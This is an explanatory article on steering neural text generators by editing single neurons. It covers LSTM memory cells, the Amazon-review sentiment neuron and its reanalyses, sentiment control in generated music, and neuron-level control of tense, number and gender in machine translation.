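# Controlling neural text generation by intervening on individual neurons

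## What does it mean to control a text generator through one neuron?

Neuron-level control of text generation means changing what a neural network writes by altering one or a few of the numbers it computes while it runs. The network may be a language model, which continues a text, or a translation system. Its weights, the parameters set during training, do not change. In the best-known case, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, held one number in a model of Amazon product reviews at a positive or negative value, and the model produced reviews with the matching sentiment.

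Controlling a text generator through one neuron is a form of activation steering, which *One Vector or Many?* (2026) defines as editing a language model's hidden states during generation without changing its weights. Most steering now changes many values at once. A single neuron would be much easier to work with, since one could look up its value, change it and observe the effect, but a network doesn't necessarily represent tense or sentiment in one neuron.

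### How a network produces text

A text generator works on tokens, which may be characters, bytes, words or pieces of words. The network takes the tokens so far as input and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A program then draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

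*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015) gives an example of a network with a vocabulary of four letters (h, e, l and o), three neurons in its internal layer, and "hello" as its training text. After the letter "h", the untrained network gives a score of 1.0 to h, 2.2 to e, −3.0 to l and 4.1 to o. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of about 84% for o and 12.5% for e. The correct next letter is e, so training would adjust the weights to make e more likely. An edit to a neuron also affects the text through these scores. If it shifts them too little to change which token the program draws, the text stays the same.

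"Hello" also shows why the network needs a memory. The first "l" should lead to another "l" and the second to "o", so the same input must give different outputs. A recurrent network manages this by carrying a vector of numbers, the hidden state h, from each step to the next:

hₜ = tanh(W·hₜ₋₁ + U·xₜ)

Here xₜ encodes the current token, W and U are weight matrices, and tanh maps every entry to a value between −1 and 1. The network computes the next token's scores from hₜ, so whatever it retains about the earlier text has to be in that vector.

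The early neuron experiments used a more elaborate recurrent design, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, which carries a second vector, the memory c. For each unit and at each step it computes a candidate value g, between −1 and 1, and three "gates" between 0 and 1:

cₜ = f·cₜ₋₁ + i·g

hₜ = o·tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory the unit keeps, the input gate i how much of the candidate it adds, and the output gate o how much of the memory appears in h. An edit to c therefore lasts beyond the step at which it is made. If we add 1 to a unit's memory and its forget gate stays at 0.9, then 0.9 of the addition remains after one step and about 0.35 after ten, not counting the edit's effects through h. Some units retain their memory much longer. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) found several whose forget gate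 was almost always above 0.9 and described them as nearly perfect integrators.

Most current language models are transformers, the architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. A transformer has no state of the LSTM kind. It keeps a separate vector for every token position and refines it layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream: it starts as an encoding of the token, every layer adds its output to it, and a last step converts the total into scores. The layers come in pairs. An attention layer moves information from one position's stream to another's, and a feed-forward layer then works on each position alone, by the formula

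FFN(x) = max(0, x·W₁ + b₁)·W₂ + b₂

In the original transformer, x has 512 entries and the intermediate vector, max(0, x·W₁ + b₁), has 2,048. Work on transformer neurons is mostly about the entries of that vector.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes a feed-forward layer's output as a sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron, weighted by the neurons' activations. Raising one neuron's activation by d therefore adds d times its vector to the residual stream, whatever the text. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectures that each vector represents a distribution over the tokens likely to come next. If that is right, raising a neuron's activation pushes the model toward certain tokens.

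### Neurons, directions and four edits

*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) defines a neuron as the output of a single dimension of any network component. This includes an LSTM memory cell, a feed-forward neuron and one coordinate of the residual stream. Other authors call the same thing a "unit", "feature" or "expert". A neuron's activation is its value at a given moment.

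A direction is a set of weights, one for each neuron in a vector. If the direction has length 1, multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products gives how far the current activations lie along it. A single neuron is the direction with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on all others, so the third neuron in a three-neuron vector is (0, 0, 1). Every edit to a neuron is therefore an edit along a direction, though most directions don't correspond to a single neuron.

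Researchers use four basic edits. In the examples, three neurons have activations (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), and a is the activation of the third, which is the target. For comparison, the last row shows an edit that adds a vector along a direction involving two neurons.

| Edit | Formula | Activations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate | a := 0 | (0.5, −1.0, 0) |
| Clamp, with c = 3 | a := c | (0.5, −1.0, 3.0) |
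| Add, with d = 1.5 | a := a + d | (0.5, −1.0, 3.5) |
| Scale, with s = 2 | a := s·a | (0.5, −1.0, 4.0) |
| Add 2 along (0.6, 0, 0.8) | whole vector + 2·(0.6, 0, 0.8) | (1.7, −1.0, 3.6) |

Clamping, adding and scaling look much alike on this one vector, but they differ once the incoming activation changes. Suppose the third neuron holds 0 at the next token. Clamping still yields 3 and adding yields 1.5, but scaling yields 0 because any multiple of zero is zero. This limits scaling in transformers of the original design, where the max(0, ·) in the feed-forward formula leaves a neuron at exactly zero whenever its input is negative. Clamping, however, discards whatever the neuron's variation was contributing to the rest of the computation. Adding preserves that variation, but repeated additions can accumulate in an LSTM's memory. With the forget gate at 0.9, adding d at every step builds towards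 a total of 10·d.

Adding and clamping differ in the same way when applied to directions. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026), which concerns speech synthesis, likens adding to open-loop control and clamping to closed-loop control. Adding shifts the state by the same amount whatever its current value, while clamping shifts it only by the amount needed to reach the target. The vector above has a component of 0.6·0.5 + 0.8·2.0 = 1.9 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Clamping that component to 3 adds 1.1 times the direction, which gives (1.16, −1.0, 2.88), and clamping again changes nothing. Ablating a direction means clamping its component to 0.

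Most authors use "ablation" to mean setting a neuron's activation to zero, but Sajjad and colleagues use it for clamping the activation at any fixed value. Setting a neuron to zero may not turn it off. Zero is the "off" value for a feed-forward neuron under max(0, ·), but an LSTM unit can be positive or negative, and if its sign carries the information, zero is an intermediate value.

The choice of axes is also open to question. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. In theory, then, no single coordinate of the stream is special. Feed-forward neurons differ because max(0, ·) acts on each one separately, so a rotation would change the result. In practice, however, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates of the stream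 do matter, and tentatively attributes this to a quirk of Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights during training.

### When to make the change

Someone who edits a neuron must also choose at which generation steps to do so. The least selective option is to edit it at every step, which suits a property that should affect the whole output, such as sentiment or speaking rate.

A translation system allows a finer intervention, because it encodes the source sentence before it writes the first word of the translation. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) ran the encoder as usual, changed the chosen neurons at one source word, and then started the decoder. They aimed to change the tense of one verb without affecting the neighbouring words. To measure how much a neuron mattered overall, they instead set it to zero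 at every source word.

In a transformer language model, one can also edit the neuron only at the last token of the prompt, the position from which the model computes the first new token. The edit then affects later tokens only indirectly, through attention layers above the edited one that draw on that position. Its effect can be strong on the next word and weak a paragraph later. Success rates for this kind of edit are therefore hard to compare with those for edits at every step, even if the neuron and the size of the edit are the same.

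### Success and damage

A success rate alone is weak evidence of control, because an edit that made a model print "wonderful" without end would pass a test for positive sentiment. When Bau and colleagues pushed a neuron for grammatical number too far, the Spanish output became nonsensical but still had the correct number. An experiment therefore needs to measure both the target property and the harm to everything else, ideally at several strengths of the edit.

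For translation the usual measure of harm is BLEU, which compares the output with a reference translation by a human. For n from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. Then

BLEU = penalty × (p₁·p₂·p₃·p₄)^(1/4)

where the penalty lowers the score of outputs that are too short. Researchers usually multiply by 100 and compute the shares over a whole test set. BLEU has an awkward property when the purpose is control, because it counts the intended change as an error. If the reference reads "the ministers signed the treaty" and the edited system produces "the ministers sign the treaty", four of the five words still match, but only two of the four word pairs do and none of the three-word sequences. Some loss of BLEU is the edit doing its job.

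A language model has no reference text to match, so researchers turn to perplexity. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N)·Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In Karpathy's example, the model gave the correct letter, e, a probability of 12.5%. This corresponds to a perplexity of 8, which is worse than guessing at random among the four letters. An unedited model should score text from an edited model, because the edited model may assign high probability to its own damaged output.

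Low perplexity usually goes with fluent text, but repetitive text can have it too. Karpathy trained a network on the essays of the investor Paul Graham and sampled from it with the "temperature" near zero, which makes the network pick the most probable character almost every time. It produced an endless loop about startups. An edit that makes a model repeat itself can therefore look harmless, or even beneficial, if judged by perplexity.

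### One neuron for each concept, or many

How much control one neuron can give depends on how the network stores what it learns. In a local representation, each concept has its own unit. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Three on-off units can represent three concepts if each has its own unit, but they can form eight patterns, so a distributed representation can fit more concepts into the same units. However, editing a single unit then changes only part of the target concept's pattern and disturbs other patterns that share the unit. Bau and colleagues related their work to this debate, which they took from neural cognitive science, and concluded that not all the information in translation models is distributed. Sajjad and colleagues describe a middle ground, with "focused" neurons that carry one concept alone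 and "group" neurons that represent a concept jointly. The word "distributed" is also ambiguous. A note on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series of interpretability articles, distinguishes composition, in which a network builds a concept out of simpler ones, from superposition, in which it packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons. Superposition is one source of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

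Karpathy and colleagues supplied some of the first evidence that trained text models contain local units. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters, and of the Linux kernel's source code, about 6.2 million. They then coloured each character by the value of one memory cell and looked for patterns. One cell tracked line length, starting high after each line break and decaying with every character until the next break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the parentheses after an "if", and one became more active as the code's indentation deepened. These cells arose in training, without anyone designing them. The quotation cell stayed on across a passage of about 230 characters, although training propagated errors back over only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that such cells form on shorter passages and then generalise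 to longer ones.

They also tested whether the networks as a whole used distant context by looking at predictions of the closing brace that ends a block of code. When the opening brace was within the last 20 characters, the LSTM was barely better than a statistical model limited to those characters. Its advantage grew as the distance increased to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank.

This is good evidence that the networks kept track of braces. It is weaker evidence about any particular cell, because the test scored the whole network's predictions and the cells were found by looking at coloured text. Sajjad and colleagues call that method subjective and note that it works poorly for neurons that play several roles or that work only in groups. The cells it picks out are also exceptions, since Karpathy wrote in his blog post that only about 5% of cells had an interpretable role and called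 the hidden state "largely distributed".

Karpathy and colleagues never changed a cell's value. A cell's value may rise and fall with quotation marks even if the network uses other cells with the same pattern to predict the closing mark. Testing this would require holding the quotation cell at its "inside" value in the middle of ordinary prose and checking whether the network produces a closing quotation mark without an opening one.

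## How did fixing one LSTM unit set the sentiment of generated reviews?

Two years after Karpathy and colleagues described their quotation cell, Radford and colleagues went further and overwrote a unit while the network was generating text. They had originally wanted to know why sentence representations learned without labels did poorly on sentiment tests. They suspected the training data, because an influential earlier model had been trained on novels and then tested on reviews of consumer goods. So they trained a language model only on reviews.

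### Training the model and finding the unit

The corpus held over 82 million Amazon reviews from 1996 to 2014, about 38 billion bytes. The network was a multiplicative LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units. It has the memory and gates of an ordinary LSTM, but the current input also changes how the previous hidden state feeds into them. The model learned to predict the next byte, and one pass over the data took about a month on four graphics processors. By the end it reached 1.12 bits per byte, a perplexity of about 2.2.

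No label for sentiment entered this training. To find out whether the model represented sentiment anyway, Radford and colleagues ran it over labelled reviews, starting each time from a state of zeros, and recorded the memory c of every unit after the last byte. They applied tanh to bring each value between −1 and 1. That gave 4,096 features per review, z₁ to z₄₀₉₆, which they passed to a logistic regression:

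P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wⱼ·zⱼ)))

This classifier is a probe, meaning that training on the labelled data sets only its weights wⱼ and offset b and leaves the language model unchanged. With a few hundred labelled sentences from film reviews, the probe beat every earlier result on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard test. On the full training set it reached 91.8%, against 90.2% for the previous best, an ensemble of 30 models.

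OpenAI's 2017 announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, reports that the probe used "surprisingly few" units, and that one of them was highly predictive by itself. On IMDB film reviews, this unit's final values formed two well-separated clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A simple threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

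The unit's value also tracked sentiment within a review. It shifted sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous", and often moved again at the end of a sentence. In a remark that 99.8 percent of something "got lost in the film", it fell after "lost" and fell further at the full stop, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

The model performed less well on Yelp reviews of businesses. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and the full set of 598,000 brought it only to 95.22%, below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used frequent word sequences. Apparently a handful of labels is enough to locate the unit and set a threshold, after which the fixed representation limits accuracy. Radford and colleagues attributed part of the shortfall to the training corpus, since product reviews don't discuss hospitality or location. They also suspected that the model gave most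 weight to the last few sentences of a long text.

A sentiment unit also appeared in a second training run. In the version of the paper submitted to ICLR 2018, Radford and colleagues report another model, trained with a different parameterisation of the weights, whose best single unit reached 92.42% on IMDB.

### What the other 4,095 units contain

The probe weights one unit most heavily partly because of how it was fitted. Fitting minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the weights. Radford and colleagues used the L1 penalty, λ·Σ|wⱼ|, because it worked better with few labels than the L2 penalty, λ·Σwⱼ².

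Suppose that unit A holds a sentiment signal and unit B holds the same signal at 80% of the strength. To classify well, the probe must put a total weight of 2 on the signal, so w_A + 0.8·w_B = 2. The L1 penalty is 2λ if the probe uses only A, 2.5λ if it uses only B, and somewhere in between if it uses both. The L1 penalty is therefore lowest when B's weight is exactly zero, even though B alone would classify every review just as well. The L2 penalty is lowest when the probe uses both units, with weights of about 1.22 for A and 0.98 for B.

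In practice, units make different errors, so combining them usually helps and an L1 probe keeps more than one. But a unit gets a non-zero weight only if, given the other units, it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. A unit with a weight near zero may therefore still carry information about sentiment.

This objection doesn't apply to the 92.30% result, because a threshold on one unit involves no L1 penalty. The inference Radford and colleagues drew from that result is less secure. They argued that because the other 4,095 units add only 0.58 points, almost all the model's sentiment information must be in this one unit. But the gain would also be small if the other units contained the same information.

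Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, distinguished between these possibilities by removing the unit from the probe's inputs and retraining the probe. They used the original model's released weights and four sets of reviews: the Stanford sentences, short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, customer product reviews, and the long IMDB reviews. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

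| Inputs to the probe | Stanford | Rotten Tomatoes | Products | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit lowers accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and accuracy rises slightly on the Stanford sentences. The remaining units do better than the sentiment unit alone on all four datasets. The three figures are closest together on IMDB, the dataset the original paper used for its comparison, which explains how it could reach its conclusion.

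Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 probes on the Stanford sentences, each with 100 units picked at random. Most scored higher than the sentiment unit alone, which fell in the lower tail of the distribution. A random hundred out of 4,096 units includes the sentiment unit about 2.4% of the time, so its presence can't explain the result. Sentiment was spread widely through the network. The unit was still exceptional, because it took about a hundred others to match it.

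Their own retrained copy of the model also had a sentiment unit, as did an earlier reproduction by Nvidia, but with the opposite sign, so high values meant negative reviews. Anyone clamping such a unit first has to check whether high values mean positive or negative sentiment.

None of this tests control directly. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from a classifier's inputs but left it running in the language model, where it still influenced the other units. Some of the sentiment information in those units may therefore have come from it. Their results show that a classifier can predict sentiment without the unit, but leave open whether the language model needs it to set sentiment when generating text.

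### The generation test

Radford and colleagues held the unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the model generated text. Their evidence is a table of ten random samples, five for each value.

The five "positive" samples are all favourable, including one that praises fitted trousers and another that describes a hammock as the best ever. The "negative" samples are more mixed. The first is a complaint about a blank package and a waste of money, but the second opens with "Great little item" and then mentions trouble attaching it to a crib. Another describes the product first as great and later as broken, and the last praises the cover and its fit before ending "Very disappointed". Radford and colleagues acknowledge that the negative samples sometimes contain positive sentences, and suggest this may be because the corpus has over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

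The same imbalance makes the negative column stronger evidence than the positive one. Suppose the unedited model wrote five positive reviews for every negative one. Five positive samples in a row would then turn up by chance about 40% of the time, so the positive column is hardly evidence that the edit worked. Five negative samples in a row would turn up about once in 7,800 attempts. Even if a strict reader accepted only three of the five as negative, the probability of getting at least three by chance would be about 3.5%. This rough calculation ignores reviews with two to four stars, but it suggests that clamping the unit did change the sentiment.

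We don't know how reliably fixing the unit changed the sentiment. The paper gives no success rate, although its probe could have scored thousands of samples. It also has no samples from the unedited model or from the model with a different unit fixed. Radford and colleagues call the text high in quality for a model that writes byte by byte, and most of it is readable. One positive sample contains the non-word "stronge" and drifts from weapons to chess, but without unedited samples we can't tell whether fixing the unit caused this or the model always wrote this way. OpenAI described the unit as a "direct dial" for sentiment, but the published test covers only two values, both at the ends of the unit's range.

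The LSTM's equations suggest how one unit could have this effect even though many others also hold information about sentiment. The unit's output enters the scores for the next byte, as well as the gates and candidate values of every unit at the following step. The generated text also spreads the effect. Once the clamp has made the model write "waste of", those words come back as input and push the other sentiment-carrying units the same way. If this explanation is right, a clamped unit only has to shift the sentiment of the first few words. Nobody has checked this for this model, which would mean recording the other units while one is clamped.

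An experiment by Donnelly and Roegiest gives a reason for fixing the unit at every step. They appended the word "Wonderful" to each test review and classified the final state again, using all the units. Accuracy on the Stanford sentences fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. One extra word had little effect on the long IMDB reviews, but ten copies reduced accuracy to 50.30%. Because the state follows the latest text so closely, the effect of setting the unit only at the start of a review would probably fade as soon as the model wrote something with the opposite sentiment.

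### Cell state or hidden state?

It is unclear whether the experiment fixed the unit's memory c or its output h. The probe uses c, but according to the caption of the samples, the fixed value was the "sentiment hidden state", and "hidden state" usually means h.

Clamping h at 1 is a stronger edit than clamping the memory c at 1. If c is clamped at 1 and the output gate o is at 0.3, the unit outputs 0.3·tanh(1), or about 0.23, and the gate still controls how much the rest of the network receives. If h is clamped at 1, the network receives 1 whatever the gate does, while c keeps changing. Clamping c at ±1 can't produce an output larger than about 0.76 in magnitude, so if the experiment fixed h, it applied a stronger push than the unit would normally give.

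The paper leaves unclear whether the fixed value was the unit's output, h, or its cell state, c. Taken literally, the caption means h, but the paper also uses "hidden state" loosely for the network's whole summary of the text so far, which it extracts from the cell states. The chosen values don't settle the question, because ±1 is the limit for both h and tanh(c). Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever's *Code for Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* only extracts features and contains no clamping. The choice matters little for reading sentiment, because the output gate is never negative and h therefore has the same sign as c. Wolfram's port of the model, *Sentiment Language Model Trained on Amazon Product Review Data*, colours text by h instead of c. Someone repeating the generation test would have to try fixing each.

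### Why did sentiment settle in one unit?

Radford and colleagues call this an open question and offer two conjectures. One is that sentiment is very useful for predicting the text of a review, so training strongly favors tracking it. For example, an annoyed writer's next words are easier to predict if the model has already registered the annoyance. The other concerns the LSTM's gates, which act on each unit separately. A single unit can easily hold a property for hundreds of bytes if its forget gate stays open, whereas a property spread over many units would need all their gates to act together.

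The two conjectures explain different parts of the result. Predictive value explains why the model represents sentiment at all, but the model could just as well represent it as a direction across many units. The gates explain why a single unit might come to represent a property, without explaining why that property would be sentiment.

One could test the first explanation by keeping the architecture and changing the corpus, for instance to text in which sentiment does little to predict what comes next. One could also set the unit to zero during prediction and measure how much the model's bits per byte increase. To test the second explanation, one could keep the reviews and change the network so that all units share the same gate values. The tanh functions also treat each unit separately, so a clean experiment would have to replace them too. If sentiment were still concentrated in one unit,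 the gates could not be the reason.

Denk (2018) began the first test in *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Freiburg. Denk trained LSTMs on subsets of the Amazon reviews. A sentiment unit appeared with 20 million reviews but not with 0.2 million, although the gates and the kind of text were the same. Neither conjecture includes the amount of data, which evidently matters.

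Denk also tried song lyrics and emails. A model trained on 57,650 lyrics developed no unit for happy or sad mood, and one trained on 23,220 emails gave uneven results for spam. The lyrics result could support the first conjecture if mood helps less in predicting a lyric than sentiment does in predicting a review, but the size of the corpus may fully explain it. The lyrics corpus had fewer texts than the smallest review corpus, which had also failed, and even the probe with all units did poorly on mood.

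### The same recipe in music

In *Learning to Generate Music With Sentiment*, Ferreira and Whitehead (2019) applied the method to piano arrangements of video game soundtracks. They wrote each piece as a sequence of symbols for notes, durations, loudness and tempo, and trained a multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next symbol. Listeners rated 95 other pieces moment by moment, which yielded 966 labelled phrases. An L1 probe on the model's final cell states classified these phrases with 89.83% accuracy.

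This time no single unit stood out. The probe kept 161 of the 4,096 units, with several large positive and negative weights. That number depends on the strength of the L1 penalty, but since the penalty tends to leave few units, 161 is a fairly clear sign that the information was spread out. The small corpus may again be partly responsible, as the model learned from only 728 pieces, plus copies at altered pitch and speed.

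Ferreira and Whitehead therefore had to set 161 numbers instead of one, and they used a genetic algorithm to find them. It started with 100 random candidates, each a list of 161 offsets between −2 and 2. The model generated 30 short texts for each candidate, and the probe classified whether they had the intended sentiment. The algorithm then averaged pairs of the better candidates, changed some offsets at random and repeated the cycle 100 times. The paper describes the offsets as additions to the "weights" of the 161 neurons, so the method may have changed the network's parameters rather than its activations, which would make it a different kind of edit from Radford's clamp.

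According to the probe, the best candidates succeeded 84% of the time when the target was positive music and 67% of the time when it was negative. These figures overstate the method's success, because the search had optimised for the same probe. Human listeners then rated three new pieces of each kind. They heard the positive pieces as positive, but heard both positive and negative passages in the negative pieces, which were lower in mood only overall. Ferreira and Whitehead suspect the training music was mostly positive, much as Radford and colleagues had suspected of the Amazon reviews.

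## How far could a few neurons change a translation?

Translation allows a stricter test of control than product reviews or music, because the source sentence determines what the output should mean. An experimenter can try to make the model translate one word differently, such as "supported" as if it were "supports", and check whether the translation of that word changed. Bau and colleagues did this for tense, number and gender in a 2018 preprint, then in a 2019 paper at the ICLR conference.

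### Ranking neurons by their counterparts in other models

They trained 18 models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three models for each language, and the other three learned to copy English sentences unchanged. Each model learned from 500,000 sentences, and the three models for each task used different parts of the corpus.

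Every model had an LSTM encoder and an LSTM decoder, with two layers of 500 units. The encoder produces one state vector for each source word. Before writing each output word, the decoder computes a weighted average of these vectors, usually with most weight on the word it is translating. Editing one source word's vector therefore mainly affects that word's translation. All the edits were to the encoder's top layer.

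To find out which of the 500 neurons a model relies on, Bau and colleagues assumed that separately trained models learn similar properties. A neuron with a close counterpart in another model should then matter more than one without. All 18 encoders read English, so the same text could go through every model, and each neuron received a score:

MaxCorr(xᵢᵐ) = max |ρ(xᵢᵐ, xⱼᵐ′)|, over all neurons j in all other models m′

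Here xᵢᵐ is the activation of neuron i in model m on each word, and ρ is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. If a neuron's strongest correlation is 0.4 with a neuron in a French model, −0.8 with one in an Arabic model, and weaker in every other model, its score is 0.8. The formula ignores the sign because the sign is arbitrary, as it was for the sentiment unit.

A second score, MinCorr, finds a neuron's best match in each of the other models and takes the lowest of those correlations, so a neuron scores high only if every other model has a similar neuron. A third, LinReg, measures how well a linear regression can predict the neuron from all 500 neurons of another model, so a neuron can also score high when the other model spreads the same information over many neurons.

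A first test in an English–Spanish model supported the rankings. Zeroing the top 50 neurons, or 10%, at every source word lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3. All three scores gave similar results.

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper from the same group, compared this ranking with simpler ones based on a neuron's variance or its distance from the mean, which require only one model. Fewer than 10% of the top 50 neurons in the simpler rankings matched those in the cross-model ranking, and ablating the neurons chosen by the simpler rankings did less damage. Comparing models evidently provides information that a neuron's own statistics do not.

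Bau and colleagues didn't check how high the best correlation would be by chance, or whether it depends on looking at single neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, added such a check when they applied the idea to transformers. They also correlated each neuron with random mixtures of another model's neurons, and called it universal only if its highest correlation with a real neuron exceeded its highest correlation with a mixture by more than 0.5, averaged over the other models. In one model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed. The erasure result seems to hold in transformers too. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found that zeroing the universal neurons, about 5% of the total, changed the predictions substantially, while zeroing non-universal ones changed them little. They describe the second group as all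 the remaining 95%, which would mean that most neurons barely affect the predictions, but they also call it a control, so it may have been a smaller sample.

### What the important neurons respond to

Many of the top-ranked neurons have no obvious use for control. A word's position in the sentence explains 92% of the variance in the highest-ranked neuron of the English–Spanish model, and eight of the top ten neurons under MinCorr are position neurons. The third-ranked neuron under MaxCorr responds to "and", "or" and similar words. The model cannot translate well without position information, so erasing position neurons does show that they are important, but there is little reason to control a translation by changing the position the decoder assigns to a word.

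Grammatical neurons appear a little further down. The 13th of the 500 detects plural nouns with an F1 score of 0.85 (F1 combines the share of plurals found with the share of detections that are correct, and 1 is perfect). The 14th is strongly positive on "islands", "activities" and "measures" and strongly negative on "states", "principles" and "aspects". English nouns have no grammatical gender, but the Spanish words for the first three are feminine and those for the others are masculine. The encoder apparently computes the gender of a Spanish noun before the decoder writes it.

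A neuron in one of the English–Arabic models is positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones, with an F1 of 0.66. It also responds correctly to "held", which suggests that it isn't just tracking endings such as "-ed", even though the models build each word's input from its characters. Nouns that end in "s", such as "videos", weakly activate it as if they were present-tense verbs. Its closest counterpart in any other model is in a French one, with a correlation of −0.69. The English copying models have only weak counterparts, with correlations of at most 0.33 in size, and Bau and colleagues infer that models represent tense because they need to translate. The Chinese models also have weaker counterparts, which is consistent with this inference because Chinese verbs don't mark tense.

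### The control protocol

The control experiment had five steps:

1. A tagger labels the words in a set of source sentences and their reference translations for the property, such as past or present.
2. An alignment program, trained on two million sentence pairs, links each source word to the word that translates it.
3. For every neuron, a simple classifier predicts the label of the translated word from the neuron's activation at the source word. It fits one bell curve to the activations for each label and compares them.
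4. At every word whose label is to change, the experimenters set the best k neurons from step 3 to a value α and let the decoder translate.
5. They tag and align the new translation. The edit succeeds if the source word now aligns with a word that has the desired label.

Step 3 uses labels, so the cross-model ranking, which needs none, had no part in choosing the neurons to edit. The edit in step 4 is a clamp, and its value comes from two averages:

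α = µ₁ + β·(µ₁ − µ₂)

According to the text, µ₁ is the neuron's mean activation for the property we want to replace, µ₂ is its mean for the property we want instead, and β sets the strength. Suppose a tense neuron averages −0.3 on past verbs and 0.5 on present ones, and we want to turn past into present. With β = 1, the formula gives −0.3 + (−0.8) = −1.1, which moves the activation away from the present mean. We need β = −1 to reach the present mean of 0.5, and β = −1.5 overshoots it to 0.9.

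So either β was negative or the description swaps the two means. If µ₁ is the mean for the target, then β = 0 gives 0.5 and β = 0.5 gives 0.9, which looks like the more natural design. The 2018 preprint by Bau and colleagues and the ICLR version have the same formula and wording, so comparing them doesn't show which reading is right. The results don't depend on the answer, because both readings can produce the same values of α. But anyone who reuses the formula should check that the edit moves toward the target.

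### How often the tense changed

The success rates all come from an English–Spanish model. Tense was the easiest property to control and required only one neuron. The table shows how many source words were translated into each tense after the edit, using the best value of α for each direction.

| Edit | Past | Present | Both | Neither | Total | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 85 | 820 | 9 | 311 | 1,225 | 67% |
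| Present to past | 1,586 | 256 | 30 | 1,363 | 3,235 | 49% |

Editing the neuron removed the original tense about equally often in both directions. After the edit from past to present, only 94 of 1,225 words, or 8%, still had a translation in the past tense, counting those marked "both". After the edit from present to past, 9% still had one in the present. The two success rates differ because 42% of the present verbs ended up with no tensed word at all, compared with a quarter of the past verbs.

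Bau and colleagues call these cases a partial success because the original tense is gone. This is generous, since a noun is not the past-tense verb the edit was meant to produce. They don't break the category down, and it probably mixes several kinds of case. The decoder may have rephrased the verb as an infinitive or a noun, as official prose often does, or the alignment program may have linked the source word to the wrong part of an altered sentence. Some words may have had no tensed translation even before the edit. It is also unclear how the count treats the Spanish imperfect, a past tense that the paper's examples label separately from "past". If imperfect verbs were counted as "neither", the 49% is too low.

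The paper reports no success rate for the unedited model or for the same edit to a different neuron. The omission hardly matters for tense, because a working translation system would not turn two-thirds of past verbs into the present by mistake. It matters more for number and gender, where the best rates were 37% and 21%, each with five neurons, because errors in tagging and alignment alone would produce some apparent successes. MIT News' *Putting neural networks under the microscope* described the tense and gender results as preliminary and quoted Belinkov calling the research "still a work in progress".

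Changing the tense lowered BLEU modestly, by about 2 points at the best success rate. The requested change itself may account for part of that drop.

### What happened at large values of α

Stronger edits did more harm to the translation. One neuron that tracks grammatical number is negative on plural nouns and positive on singular ones. The table shows the Spanish translation of "The interested parties" when that neuron is clamped at the noun.

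| α | Translation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | abiertas particulares | plural |
| −0.5 | Observaciones interesadas | plural |
| −0.25 to 0 | Las partes interesadas | plural |
| 0.125 | La parte interesada | singular |
| 0.25 | Cuestion interesada | singular |
| 0.5 and 1 | Gran útil | singular |

At 0.125 the edit works as intended. The article and the adjective become singular along with the noun, although the edit didn't change their neurons. Bau and colleagues attribute this to what the decoder has learned about Spanish. At 0.25 the noun becomes "question", and at 0.5 the output means something like "great useful", though the number is still correct. The useful range is narrow in this example, which the researchers say they picked by hand. The neuron must affect more than number, at least at values that are unusual for the word.

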